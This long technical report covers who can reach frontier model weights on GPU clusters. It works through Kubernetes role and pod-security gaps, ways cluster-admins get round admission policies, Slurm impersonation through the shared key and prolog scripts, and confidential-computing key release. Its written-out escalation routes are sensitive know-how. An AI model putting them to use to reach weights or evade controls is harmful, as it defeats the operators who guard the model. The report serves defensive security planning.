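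DaemonSets also make it easier for an attacker with root on one node to reach the rest. Suppose a DaemonSet runs a monitoring agent on all 128 servers of the training cluster, and the agent's service account has the nodes/proxy permission for every node. Anyone with root on one server can read the agent's token and use it to run commands in pods on the other 127, so every server is only as secure as the least protected one. Kubernetes advises operators to run pods with powerful permissions on as few nodes as possible and away from untrusted workloads. Operators can't do that with an agent that has to run on every node, so they have to reduce its permissions instead.

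Kubernetes has begun to tie such permissions to the node a program runs on. According to its documentation for a controller that tracks whether nodes are ready, the programs that report each node's condition could once update the status of every node, so an attacker on one node could falsify reports about all of them. With constrained impersonation, each program can change only its own node's status. Drivers for Dynamic Resource Allocation, the newer Kubernetes mechanism for assigning GPUs to pods, have similar permissions that distinguish a driver's own node from any other. These changes limit what a stolen token can do to the rest of the cluster, but a GPU driver still has full power over the node it is on.

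Google Cloud also warns about system workloads that have permission to modify themselves. Some use it to adjust their own memory or processor limits, but it can also let them switch to a more powerful service account in the same namespace. An attacker who has already compromised a node could use this to gain wider access. Google recommends a policy that stops pods from changing their service account, with exceptions for the components that manage the cluster.

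### A support role, worked through

A hypothetical company has eight "ML platform support" engineers who help researchers whose jobs fail and test new container images before a long run. The platform team gives them a role that lets them create and view pods in the training namespace. The role doesn't let them read Secrets, create volumes or enter running containers. The namespace contains a claim on the volume with the two-terabyte checkpoint, a Secret with the key to a bucket of earlier models, and the training job's service account.

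A support engineer who can create pods can mount the checkpoint volume in one and read the current model. She can also mount the Secret that holds the key to the earlier models and use that key to fetch them. If she runs a pod as the training job's service account, she can do whatever the job is allowed to do. An auditor who checks whether she has permission to read Secrets will correctly find that she doesn't, but that check doesn't cover what she can read through a pod she creates.

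If the cluster has no admission rules for pods, she can also get access outside the training namespace by starting a privileged pod and becoming root on its node. A pod's definition can request a particular node, so she could choose one where another team's inference server is running an unreleased model.

#### Adding pod security standards

Kubernetes publishes two standards for limiting pods. Baseline bans privileged containers, direct access to the node's files and other well-known ways out of a container. Restricted also bans containers from running as root and limits pods to certain types of storage, among other conditions. Either standard prevents someone from using a pod to get root on the node, unless the container software has a flaw.

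Neither standard protects the weights in the training namespace. Both allow a pod to mount Secrets and existing volume claims and to specify its service account, because ordinary workloads need to. The standards protect the node from the pod, but the engineer doesn't need access to the node to read a checkpoint that her pod can mount.

The Baseline and Restricted standards differ in one way that matters for weights. Baseline lets a pod mount an NFS share directly, without a persistent volume or a claim, while Restricted bans this. Under Baseline, the person who creates the pod can also choose the user ID it runs under. If the storage server trusts the user IDs that nodes send, the mount and the chosen ID may be enough to read the checkpoints.

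#### Moving the role to another namespace

The platform team could instead let the support engineers create pods only in a separate support namespace that has no claim on the checkpoint volume, no storage keys and a service account without access to models. The engineers could then no longer use the training job's storage or identity. But unless the team enforces pod security standards, a privileged pod in the new namespace is just as dangerous as one in the old, because namespaces separate only API objects and pods from both may still run on the same node.

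| What the support role reaches | Training namespace, no pod standard | Training namespace, Restricted | Support namespace, no pod standard | Support namespace, Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint volume, through the existing claim | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Storage key and the training job's service account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checkpoint share, by direct NFS mount (if the server trusts the node) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
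| Root on a node, and the weights there | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only a separate namespace combined with the Restricted standard closes all four routes. This still relies on containers staying isolated on shared nodes, so it would be safer for the team to keep support pods off the nodes that hold weights. A few GPUs set aside for testing images might be enough.

After the change, the engineers can no longer restart the real training job themselves. The team would have to restore that ability in a narrower form, perhaps through a controller that restarts a job exactly as its owner defined it.

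### Who can remove the policy

The arrangement above depends on admission rules, and in most clusters those rules are objects or labels that administrators can change through the API. A cluster-admin can delete a rule, start the pod it would have blocked and put the rule back. Another rule can't prevent this, because the API server doesn't apply these rules to changes in the admission configuration. If it did, a mistaken rule could block its own repair (Kubernetes, May 2026). In-cluster policy therefore restricts the eight support engineers well but hardly restricts a cluster-admin.

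Policies loaded from files are an attempt to close this gap. The operator stores them on the API server's own disk, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can see or change them through the API, and they can block changes to the ordinary admission rules. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, explicitly covers administrators who delete critical policies on purpose. Kubernetes introduced the feature as experimental in version 1.36 and moved it to beta in version 1.37 on 26 August 2026. Operators still have to write the policies and install them on each API server separately, because the servers don't synchronise these files, according to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*.

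A file-based admission policy can stop a cluster-admin from creating a privileged pod but not from reading Secrets, because admission control covers only requests that change something or open a connection to a pod. The policy also has no effect on requests sent directly to the kubelet.

Operators can restrict reads with an external authorisation service, which they configure in a file on the API server. Kubernetes lets them place it ahead of RBAC, where it can refuse requests that a role would have allowed. RBAC has no deny rules of its own, but the service could deny everyone except the training job's own account access to the Secrets in the training namespace, although members of system:masters could still read them.

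Both measures depend on who can write to the API server's disk. The sample policy that Kubernetes publishes bans privileged containers everywhere except in kube-system, the namespace for the cluster's own components. If the operator copied it unchanged, a cluster-admin could start a privileged pod in kube-system on the API server's machine and edit the policy file from there. An operator can tighten that exception, but on a self-managed cluster the platform engineers usually have root on that machine anyway. In a managed service, the provider runs the machine, so the customer's administrators can't alter the files, but they may not be able to install any either unless the provider offers a way.

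## Slurm operators, administrators and service accounts

Slurm has its own administrator levels, but none of them grants permission to read files. A job normally runs under the Unix account of the person who submitted it and can open any file that account can open. To find out who can reach the weights through Slurm, an auditor has to identify everyone who can run a program on a node under a researcher's account or as root, including some people who have no administrator level in Slurm.

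The phrase "Slurm operator" can cause errors in such an audit because it has three meanings. Operator is a privilege level in Slurm's accounting database. People also use the word for the engineers who run the scheduler, who often have root on its controller. And slurm-operator is the part of Slinky that sets up and manages Slurm inside Kubernetes. An access list entry of "Slurm operators: 6" could mean six accounts with the database level or six engineers with root, who have far more access to the weights.

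### What each level may do

Slurm charges every job to an account, which is a budget such as "pretraining", not a login. A Coordinator manages one such account. According to SchedMD's *User Permissions* (2020), a Coordinator can add users and sub-accounts, change their limits, and cancel or requeue the account's jobs, but can't raise limits above those of the parent account.

An Operator can add, change or remove any user or account in the database, appoint other Operators, and see information that the site hides from ordinary users. Operators can also manage reservations, which set nodes aside for particular people. According to SchedMD's manual for *scontrol*, the main administrative command, an Operator can change, hold, suspend or requeue anybody's job, without the policy limits that apply to the job's owner.

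An Administrator has the same power over the database and can also alter anything on the controller "as if they were the SlurmUser or root". SlurmUser is the controller's service account. Only Administrators can define nodes and partitions (queues with their own sets of nodes) or make the Slurm programs reread their configuration or shut down. Root and the service account are automatically Administrators. On a cluster without the accounting database service, they are the only ones, because the site can't appoint others.

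### Whether an Operator can read weights

Suppose an Operator adds herself to the pretraining account. She can now submit jobs that count toward that account's usage, perhaps on nodes that mount the two-terabyte checkpoint. The jobs still run under her own user ID, so she can't open the checkpoint if only the pretraining team's Unix group may read it. The Slurm account and the Unix group may share a name, but adding someone to one doesn't add them to the other.

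This protection depends on strict file permissions. A site might leave cached checkpoints readable by every user of a node, assuming that only the pretraining team can run jobs there. An Operator at that site can give herself access to the node and then read the files. An Operator could also gain access to the files if the site ran a script that copied Slurm account membership into Unix groups.

An Operator can also retrieve other people's batch scripts, the files of instructions that start their jobs. SchedMD otherwise reserves these for the job's owner, so even a Coordinator can't retrieve them. A script usually shows where the checkpoint is, but that doesn't help an Operator who lacks permission to read the checkpoint. If a researcher has pasted a storage key into the script, however, the Operator can use the key to download the weights.

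The Operator level is more dangerous when the Operator also has root on a node. An Operator can change which nodes a waiting job requires, so she may be able to move a training job to a machine where she has root. For example, a support engineer might have root on two test machines and the Operator level for clearing stuck queues. Together these rights may be enough to reach the weights, even though neither looks alarming on its own. Keeping the test machines in a separate Slurm cluster would prevent this.

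It is less clear whether an Operator can promote herself to Administrator. The level is a field in each user's database record, and SchedMD's manual for the database command, *sacctmgr*, lists its values as None, Operator and Admin. An Operator can modify any user's record, but *User Permissions* mentions only that Operators can add other Operators and doesn't specify who can grant Administrator. A site should test this on its own version of Slurm before treating the two levels as separate.

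Slurm's database service records changes to accounts and permissions, including who made them and when, so a promotion through the normal tools should appear in that record. Administrators of the underlying MySQL database could bypass the record by editing the field directly.

### Whether an Administrator can

According to the scontrol manual, only root and the service account can request a login token in another user's name, even though the description of the Administrator level suggests that an Administrator can do anything the service account can. The level also doesn't give its holder root on any machine. An Administrator can tell Slurm to reread its configuration file, but needs write access to the file to change it.

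On paper, an Administrator has no direct way to run a program as a researcher, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Administrators can do everything an Operator can, including moving jobs between nodes, and the few exceptions to their powers are easy to overlook. The restriction may not matter in practice, because the people given this level are often engineers who already have root on the controller.

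### The service account and the controller

The controller, slurmctld, usually runs under its own service account. The program on each node, slurmd, normally runs as root because it has to start every job under its owner's user ID, which an ordinary account can't do. If slurmd ran as an ordinary user, every job on the node would run as that user too, and researchers would lose the separation between their files.

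Every node has a program running as root that starts jobs under whatever identity the controller gives it. SchedMD tells sites to keep user and group IDs the same across the cluster, so a researcher has the same ID on the controller and the nodes. Someone who controls slurmctld could have a node start a program under the ID of the researcher who owns the checkpoints. Root squashing wouldn't stop this, because the program's file requests would carry the researcher's ID.

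#### Tokens

Slurm can also accept signed tokens as proof of identity, mainly for programs that use its web interface. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* warns: "The power to create JWTs is the power of root on a cluster." Root and the service account can issue a token for any user, and a job submitted with that token has the user's file access. Tokens last 30 minutes by default, but the issuer can create one that never expires. The signing key belongs on the controller, where only root and the service account should be able to read it.

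Some companies connect Slurm to their general login system instead. Slurm then accepts tokens signed with that system's keys, each of which can sign a token for any user. The login system's administrators can therefore gain access to the weights, even if they have no account on the cluster. So can anyone who controls a proxy that checks users' identities for Slurm, because the proxy has a token that lets it act for any of them.

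Automation can need similar power. A support ticket from a site in Ghent, *submit non-root jobs in rootonly partition* (hpc-ops, 2020), described a robot that had to submit high-priority jobs as ordinary users. The administrators had tried a Slurm option meant to let root do this, but it didn't work. SchedMD declined to restore it, citing security concerns such as exposing root's environment, and suggested sudo, the standard Linux tool for running a command as another user. That may be safer, but the robot can still act as any user it serves, and so can anyone who can change its code.

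### The shared key

The machines in a Slurm cluster authenticate each other using a shared secret key. By default, Slurm does this with a separate program called MUNGE, but since version 23.11 it has also had its own mechanism. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, both require the key on the controller, the database host and every node. MUNGE also requires it on every machine from which people submit jobs. When a researcher submits a job, software on her machine uses the key to confirm her user ID, and the controller accepts that ID.

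The same key is used to create and check these credentials, so anyone who has it can create a valid credential for any user ID, including those of root and the service account. On the training cluster, root can read the key on all 128 servers, as well as on the controller and the login servers.

This greatly increases what root on one machine can reach. Even if pipeline parallelism leaves most of the model on other machines, someone with root on that machine can use the key to submit a job as a researcher and read the whole checkpoint from another server. Someone with root on a login server that doesn't mount the checkpoint store can do the same. A site can't give a node a weaker version of the shared key, though it can restrict a Kubernetes monitoring agent's permissions.

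The key may also lead to root on other nodes, because Slurm accepts jobs from root unless the site disables them. The sample partition in SchedMD's scontrol manual allows root jobs. Sites should disable them on any partition that holds weights, although this doesn't stop a job submitted in a researcher's name.

Installation tools often handle the key too. Ubuntu's *Cryptography and authentication* describes packages that generate it automatically, and whoever controls such a tool may be able to copy it. After an administrator leaves, the site should replace the key. Since version 24.05, Slurm's own mechanism has made this easier because it can hold several keys at once, each with an optional expiry date, so the site can introduce a new one without restarting the whole cluster.

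### Scripts and configuration

Most sites attach scripts to the start and end of jobs, for instance to check that the GPUs are healthy or to delete temporary files. A script that runs beforehand is a prolog, and one that runs afterwards is an epilog. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists the account that each of them uses:

- The main prolog and epilog on a compute node run under slurmd's account, which is normally root. They run outside the job's control group, the kernel mechanism that can limit a job to its own GPUs.
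- The controller's prolog and epilog run under the controller's service account, which can issue tokens for any user.
- The task prolog and task epilog run on the compute node as the user who launched the work.

Anyone who can edit the main epilog can run code as root on every node that a job used, after the job ends. The task prolog is easier to overlook because it doesn't involve root, but it has the researcher's access to the checkpoint store and starts with the same environment variables as her program, including any storage token. Where the storage server restricts root, the task prolog can give better access to the weights than a root script.

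The configuration file determines which scripts run. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* says the file should be consistent across all nodes, so sites tend to distribute it from one place. Niflheim's *Slurm configuration* describes "configless" clusters, in which slurmd fetches its configuration from the controller when it starts. Many sites keep the file and the scripts in a code repository and deploy them automatically. An engineer who can approve changes to that repository may be able to run code as root on every GPU node, even if Slurm's database lists her admin level as None.

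### Slurm and Kubernetes compared

| | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run code as another user | Root on the controller and the service account; anyone with the shared key or a token-signing key; anyone who controls the task prolog | Anyone who can create pods, for the service accounts in that namespace; anyone who can request other accounts' tokens or impersonate them |
| Who can obtain root on a node | Anyone who controls the main prolog or epilog, or the configuration; anyone with the shared key, if root jobs are allowed | Anyone who can create privileged pods or change the software in existing ones |
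| What the system logs | Jobs and database changes, if the site uses the accounting database; batch scripts and submission details only if the site turns this on | API requests, if the site turns on auditing; requests sent straight to the kubelet bypass this log |

A platform team can restrict a Kubernetes service account to one model's files, but a Slurm job usually runs under a person's user account and can read everything that person can. Someone who impersonates a senior researcher may therefore get several models at once.

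Slurm's job records are weak evidence of impersonation because they list an impersonator's job under the researcher's name. Storing batch scripts in the accounting database lets an investigator see what a suspicious job was supposed to do. A plugin can also write each submission's options and environment variables to the system log, but it covers only Slurm's command-line tools, so a job submitted through the web interface wouldn't appear there. Environment variables often contain storage keys, so the log may need protecting. Whoever controls the configuration can also switch off job accounting.

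### Slurm on Kubernetes

On a cluster that uses Slinky, a Kubernetes cluster-admin also controls the scheduler. She can open a session in the controller's pod, replace its container image or read the shared key, which must be available to the pods that use it. She doesn't need any admin level in Slurm's database, and a review of Slurm's administrators won't find her.

Narrower Kubernetes permissions can be enough too. CoreWeave's *Overview of Slurm Prolog and Epilog scripts in SUNK* explains that SUNK, the cloud company's version of Slurm on Kubernetes, stores these scripts in ConfigMaps, the Kubernetes objects for non-secret settings. Any change to the scripts spreads to all the Slurm nodes. TensorWave, another GPU cloud provider that runs Slurm in pods, says its prolog and epilog scripts run as root on the worker pod. On a cluster that works in both these ways, someone who can edit ConfigMaps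 in Slurm's namespace can become root in every pod that runs jobs, which few people reviewing a role would expect from permission to edit settings.

Root in a worker pod is enough to reach weights that the pod's jobs load or mount, but it doesn't normally extend to the rest of the node unless the pod is privileged. Running Slurm on Kubernetes can narrow what a Slurm administrator can reach, because she may no longer have root on the node. But it also adds every Kubernetes cluster-admin to the people who can control Slurm.

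### Separations within Slurm

A site can often make someone a Coordinator instead of an Operator. In *How to elevate a user for restricted semi-admin permissions*, Feinstein (2023) asked SchedMD on behalf of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory how a user could manage other people's jobs within a single account. SchedMD's engineer made a test user the Coordinator of one account and submitted two jobs as a different user, one to that account and one to another. The Coordinator could see and cancel the job in her account, but the other job didn't appear in her list, and Slurm blocked her attempt to cancel it.

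The Coordinator role would suit a team lead who has to stop runaway jobs at night. A Coordinator can still change jobs within the account, so the site shouldn't also give her root on a node that could run them.

By default, any user can list everyone's jobs and see which nodes they run on. The PrivateData setting can hide this from ordinary users, which makes it harder to find out where a particular model is running. It doesn't protect the model's files, and Operators can still see the hidden information.

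Sites can also restrict who logs in to compute nodes, usually with the login module pam_slurm_adopt. As Tina Friedrich explained in *pam_slurm_adopt not working for all users* (2021), a mailing-list discussion, the module checks only whether an already authenticated user has a job on the node. This keeps a researcher off nodes that are running other teams' models. It does little to stop someone who can submit jobs to those nodes or reserve them for herself.

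Slurm can give each job a private temporary directory and delete it when the job ends. Programs often put working copies of files in temporary directories, and this setting prevents other users from finding checkpoint fragments there during or after the job. Root on the node can still read them while the job is running.

Finally, a site can reduce the number of machines that hold the shared key. Researchers can use tokens to submit jobs through Slurm's web interface from machines that don't have the key. Someone with root on such a machine could still steal the tokens of people who use it, but couldn't impersonate everyone else. The site can cap how long those tokens last, although the cap doesn't apply to the service account. The main drawback is inconvenience, because researchers debug with interactive jobs, which Slurm doesn't currently support with tokens.

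## Confidential computing: whether a host administrator can be locked out

The restraints on administrators described so far are software, and someone with enough control over the machine can change them. Confidential computing puts the restraint in the processor. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. An administrator with root on the host can still stop the program, but shouldn't be able to read its memory or attach a debugger to it. The hardware can also provide attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running in the protected area.

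On GPU servers, the protected area is usually a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares the physical server. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can read all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP block that access, which makes the virtual machine confidential. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can extend the protection to GPU memory.

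### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025) gives a reference design for serving a model this way. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, is now called Irregular.) Suppose a company uses a similar design to serve the hypothetical one-terabyte model from a single eight-GPU server. On a standard server, root could read the whole model.

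Before the weights reach the cluster, the company encrypts them with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key management service outside the cluster. The encrypted weights can go into ordinary storage. Cluster administrators and anyone with root on the host may still be able to copy or delete these files, but they can't read them. A thief could keep a copy, hoping to get the key later, so the storage still needs some protection.

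A program on the host then starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPUs to it. Someone with root on the host controls this program, so they can choose which image the machine starts from and tamper with that image beforehand. A cluster-admin may be able to do the same through the orchestrator. Neither can hide the change, because the hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software that loads.

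The GPUs start in confidential mode and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on an encryption key with each GPU. Root gains nothing by replacing the driver on the host, because that driver doesn't control these GPUs. Hardware technicians also lose a route to the weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU in this mode blocks the server's management controller from workload data and gives it only general information about the card's health.

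The virtual machine still has no data key. To get one, it sends the key service a hardware-signed measurement of itself and a public key it has just generated. Each GPU supplies its own report, signed with a private key the manufacturer fused into the chip. The key service, or a verifier it trusts, checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values. The request crosses the host's network, so an administrator with root can delay or block it. If she has started an altered image, the measurements won't match and the service should refuse to release the key.

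If the evidence passes, the key service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so root on the host can't use a copy of the reply. This step is safe only if the cluster's administrators have no control over the key service. If the service ran as an ordinary pod in the same cluster, a cluster-admin could open a session in that pod and take the keys.

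The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts them again for the GPUs. It then places them in a bounce buffer, a part of host memory that both it and the GPUs can reach. Root can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. The GPUs decrypt the weights into their own protected memory, and the model starts answering queries. From then on, root and the cluster-admin can shut the server down, cut off its network or watch how much traffic it handles.

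Root also controls much of what the virtual machine receives, including its network traffic and the files it loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads this data could let an attacker run code inside the virtual machine. They advise keeping the machine's image small, with no unnecessary libraries or open ports.

### Administrators inside the boundary

Encrypting memory does not stop someone who can run a program inside the protected machine. Whether a Kubernetes cluster-admin can do that depends on how much of the cluster runs inside that machine.

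One option is to make each Kubernetes node a confidential virtual machine, which puts the kubelet and all the node's pods inside the same boundary. This keeps out the cloud provider's staff and anyone with root on the physical host, but the cluster-admin can still open a session in the inference container and read the weights there, or start a privileged pod on the same node. Google's Confidential GKE Nodes work this way, which explains Google's warning about users with node-level access.

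*Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) describes Google's recommended order for introducing such protections. Confidential nodes come in the first phase, and a policy that allows only signed images comes in the second. An operator who has finished only the first phase has encrypted memory but may not yet restrict which images can run in it.

The other option is to give each pod its own confidential virtual machine, which is known as confidential containers. The kubelet stays outside the virtual machine, and a small agent inside carries out the kubelet's requests to start containers, run commands and return logs. Without further restrictions, a cluster-admin could use the agent to open a shell in the inference container. The hardware would not flag this as abnormal, because the approved software would be working as designed.

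Confidential containers therefore also need a policy inside the virtual machine that defines which requests the agent must refuse. The policy should block interactive sessions and any image the company hasn't approved. It also has to lock the container's command, environment variables and storage, because an administrator might otherwise start an approved image with a command that copies the weights to another disk.

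The hardware's measurement must include the policy. Otherwise, an administrator could start the same image with a more permissive policy and still receive the key. A cluster-admin can bypass an ordinary admission rule, but if she changes a measured policy, the key service will not release the key.

Sources differ on what to put in the image. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting the container image so that the model is unusable until it reaches a verified environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic keep secrets out of the image and use a general-purpose program that can load many models. Their approach seems easier to audit, because the program can be open to inspection and needn't change for each new model.

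Debugging features can also undo the protection. Some protected environments have a debug mode in which the host can inspect the program, and a key service must never release a key to a machine in that mode. NVIDIA's GPUs have a separate development mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables performance counters. These counters can reveal something about what a program is doing, so the key service should refuse to release keys in that mode as well.

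Locking administrators out makes the server harder to repair. On-call engineers can't attach a debugger from the host when the server hangs, and the usual GPU profiling tools don't work in confidential mode. The engineers have to rely on whatever logs and health information the image's developers chose to export, much as they would on a fleet without remote shells.

### What the hardware supports

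RAND judged in mid-2024 that confidential computing for GPUs was promising but not ready for production. NVIDIA had introduced it with its Hopper generation, offering early access in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. Hopper can protect a single GPU or eight GPUs assigned to one virtual machine, but with eight, the data they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, isn't encrypted. This data is mainly intermediate results when a model split by tensor parallelism runs inference, but it includes the weights themselves in fully sharded training.

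Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink and supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Software support came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still listed the B200 only in a single-GPU configuration (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, were running models on eight B200s with encrypted links.

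NVIDIA's newest platform, Rubin, is meant to extend the boundary to a full rack, which NVIDIA says is a first for a trusted execution environment. Its main product joins 72 GPUs into one system. In July 2026, NVIDIA said Rubin was ramping up to full production. A rack-sized boundary would help with models too large for one server, but the performance measurements discussed here are all from Hopper and Blackwell.

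### The cost in speed

Inference figures come from three main tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a test of Hopper GPUs at ETH Zurich. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports the company's own test of a server with B300 GPUs, a later version of Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each of their tests with protection on and off on the same server, and also measured training.

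| Source | Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4–8% of throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Inference, 397-billion-weight model | 1–7.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Inference, 229-billion-weight model, tuned software | About 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | The same model and software | About 1.5% of throughput |
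| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, standard software | 35–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

NVIDIA claims in a headline that protected inference runs at 98% of normal performance. That is closer to the best case than the typical one, since the average loss across the fourteen settings in its table is just under 4%. Even a 4% loss is unlikely to stop a company from protecting a valuable model.

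The difference between 3% and 35% comes largely from software. Each time the CPU sends work to the GPU, it has to use an encrypted channel, which increases the time from 3.5 microseconds to 15.7. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that sent work to the GPU about 180 times per token. With protection on, each token took 2.4 times as long to produce. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single piece of work, each token took only 4% longer. Standard inference software also tends to wait while results travel back from the GPU, and changes that remove this wait brought the performance loss on one GPU below 1%.

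Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduces performance, and software can't remove that overhead. The traffic is heaviest when the model first processes a prompt, so the percentage loss is largest for short answers. In one test on eight GPUs, performance fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

Loading the weights is slower too, because each GPU can receive only about ten gigabytes per second through the encrypted path. Each of the eight GPUs needs 125 gigabytes of the one-terabyte model, so loading takes at least 12.5 seconds. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more to operators who often switch models on the same GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found switching slower with protection on.

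### Training across many servers

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that confidential training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Sending data in larger batches reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about three times. But NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the study used custom GPU programs to imitate the encryption. The measurements on Blackwell hardware are therefore a better guide to training within one server.

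But Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across many servers, which is how large models are trained. They explain that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card exchange data directly with GPU memory. Data going to another server therefore has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, using the same encrypted path that slows loading. Lee and colleagues also expected the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server.

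This could seriously slow the hypothetical 128-server training run. With full sharding, each server has to collect nearly all of the two terabytes of weights from the others. If each of a server's eight GPUs received ten gigabytes per second, this would take roughly 25 seconds, even with no other traffic on the path, and a training step usually needs the weights more than once. Pipeline parallelism would reduce the traffic, but engineers would have to design the run around the bandwidth limit.

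A newer standard called TDISP may remove the bottleneck. It lets a GPU or network card join the protected virtual machine directly, so data no longer goes through bounce buffers. Direct transfers between servers require the CPU, the GPU and the network card to all support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a future possibility for their system.

RAND's 2024 judgement is therefore out of date for inference on one server, where the hardware can already be bought and the cost is low. It still seems right for large training runs. A company might protect its inference servers from host administrators while anyone with root on a training node can still read the checkpoints. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a protected environment or tightly securing the training servers and destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready. A company can't destroy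 the unencrypted weights while researchers still need them.

### Limits of the protection

#### Dependence on the CPU

According to Thiergart and colleagues, a Blackwell GPU relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. The virtual machine contains the GPU's driver and the keys for communicating with the GPU, so an administrator who got past Intel's or AMD's protection could probably reach the weights on the GPU as well.

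Thiergart and colleagues say that at SL5 the accelerator should control its own memory isolation, so that even a fully privileged host can't override it. They point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as a promising example. Its security doesn't depend on trusting the CPU. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host may access, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order.

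The order matters because a compromised host could combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence. One approved operation might move a block of weights into the area for results, and another might send the contents of that area to the host. Checking each operation's signature wouldn't prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial products have no defence against such sequences. They suggest companies could instead merge many operations into larger GPU programs and verify each program before use. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

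#### Physical attacks

Thiergart and colleagues also say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. But Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design covers "basic" physical attacks, such as a device placed on the connection between CPU and GPU to record traffic, though not "sophisticated" ones. In 2025, several research teams published physical attacks on the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors.

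Hardware technicians could exploit this gap because they can open the server. RAND requires protected environments to withstand physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. A company aiming for either level can't rely on current confidential computing alone and must also control physical access to the machines.

#### Hidden components

Outsiders can inspect only part of NVIDIA's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the GPU's kernel module is the only open-source component, and offers informed guesses about parts that its experiments couldn't reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper, also found the system proprietary, complex and hard to examine. Both teams reported security findings to NVIDIA. Attestation can prove that a GPU is running NVIDIA-approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

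### Who controls the images and the keys

Confidential computing shifts control over access to the weights from the people who run the host to the people who decide what may run inside the protected machine and what may receive the decryption key. Suppose 60 people have root on a company's inference servers. Once the company adopts confidential computing, three people can approve images and two can edit the key-release policy. If the hardware works as intended, the 60 can no longer read the weights on those servers, but any of the five may be able to.

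Someone who can edit the key policy has the shortest route to the weights. She can add a rule that lets her own account use the key, then decrypt a stored copy without touching the inference server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and gains access to the key with a simple policy edit.

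Someone who approves images can accept a version that sends the weights elsewhere. That version would pass attestation because its measurement would be on the approved list. An engineer who controls the build server may have similar power without approving images, because they can insert code into an image after others have reviewed its source. An attacker can do the same through a developer's laptop or a library that the image includes.

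Reproducible builds make such tampering easier to catch. Two people build the image separately from the same source and compare the results, which should be identical. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the image. If both builders use the same compromised compiler, however, they could get the same tampered result.

Confidential computing stops engineers with root on the hosts from reading the inference server's memory, but it achieves little if the same engineers can approve a different image or edit the key policy. These engineers often run the build system too, and may administer the company's cloud account. To lock its host administrators out, the company has to give those tasks to other people.

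The location of the key service affects who else can reach the weights:

- A cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use and may already support attestation. The provider could technically use the keys, and so could anyone who takes over the company's cloud account.
- A key service on the company's own machine removes the cloud account from the picture. The company then has to protect the keys and check attestation correctly itself, which is difficult engineering.
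- A key service inside the protected environment means that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand this. It is hard to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

Wherever the key service runs, the company should record every key release, preferably in a log that neither host administrators nor policy editors can alter. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights. Unexpected requests would then fail, but a crashed server couldn't restart until someone brought the service back online.

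The company also has to withdraw approval from old images. An administrator with root on the host can choose which image to start. If an earlier version with a known flaw is still approved, she can start it, receive the key legitimately and use the flaw to read the weights.

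## Whether these roles belong in the highest privilege tier

On a cluster that holds a frontier model's weights, most people with root, cluster-admin or control of Slurm belong in the highest privilege tier, and a company can move them down only by taking powers away from them. Companies with many administrators usually sort their accounts into such tiers and protect each tier differently. Top-tier accounts have few holders, dedicated computers and close monitoring. An engineer in a lower tier may work from the laptop she uses for email, and a thief could use her account for months before anyone noticed.

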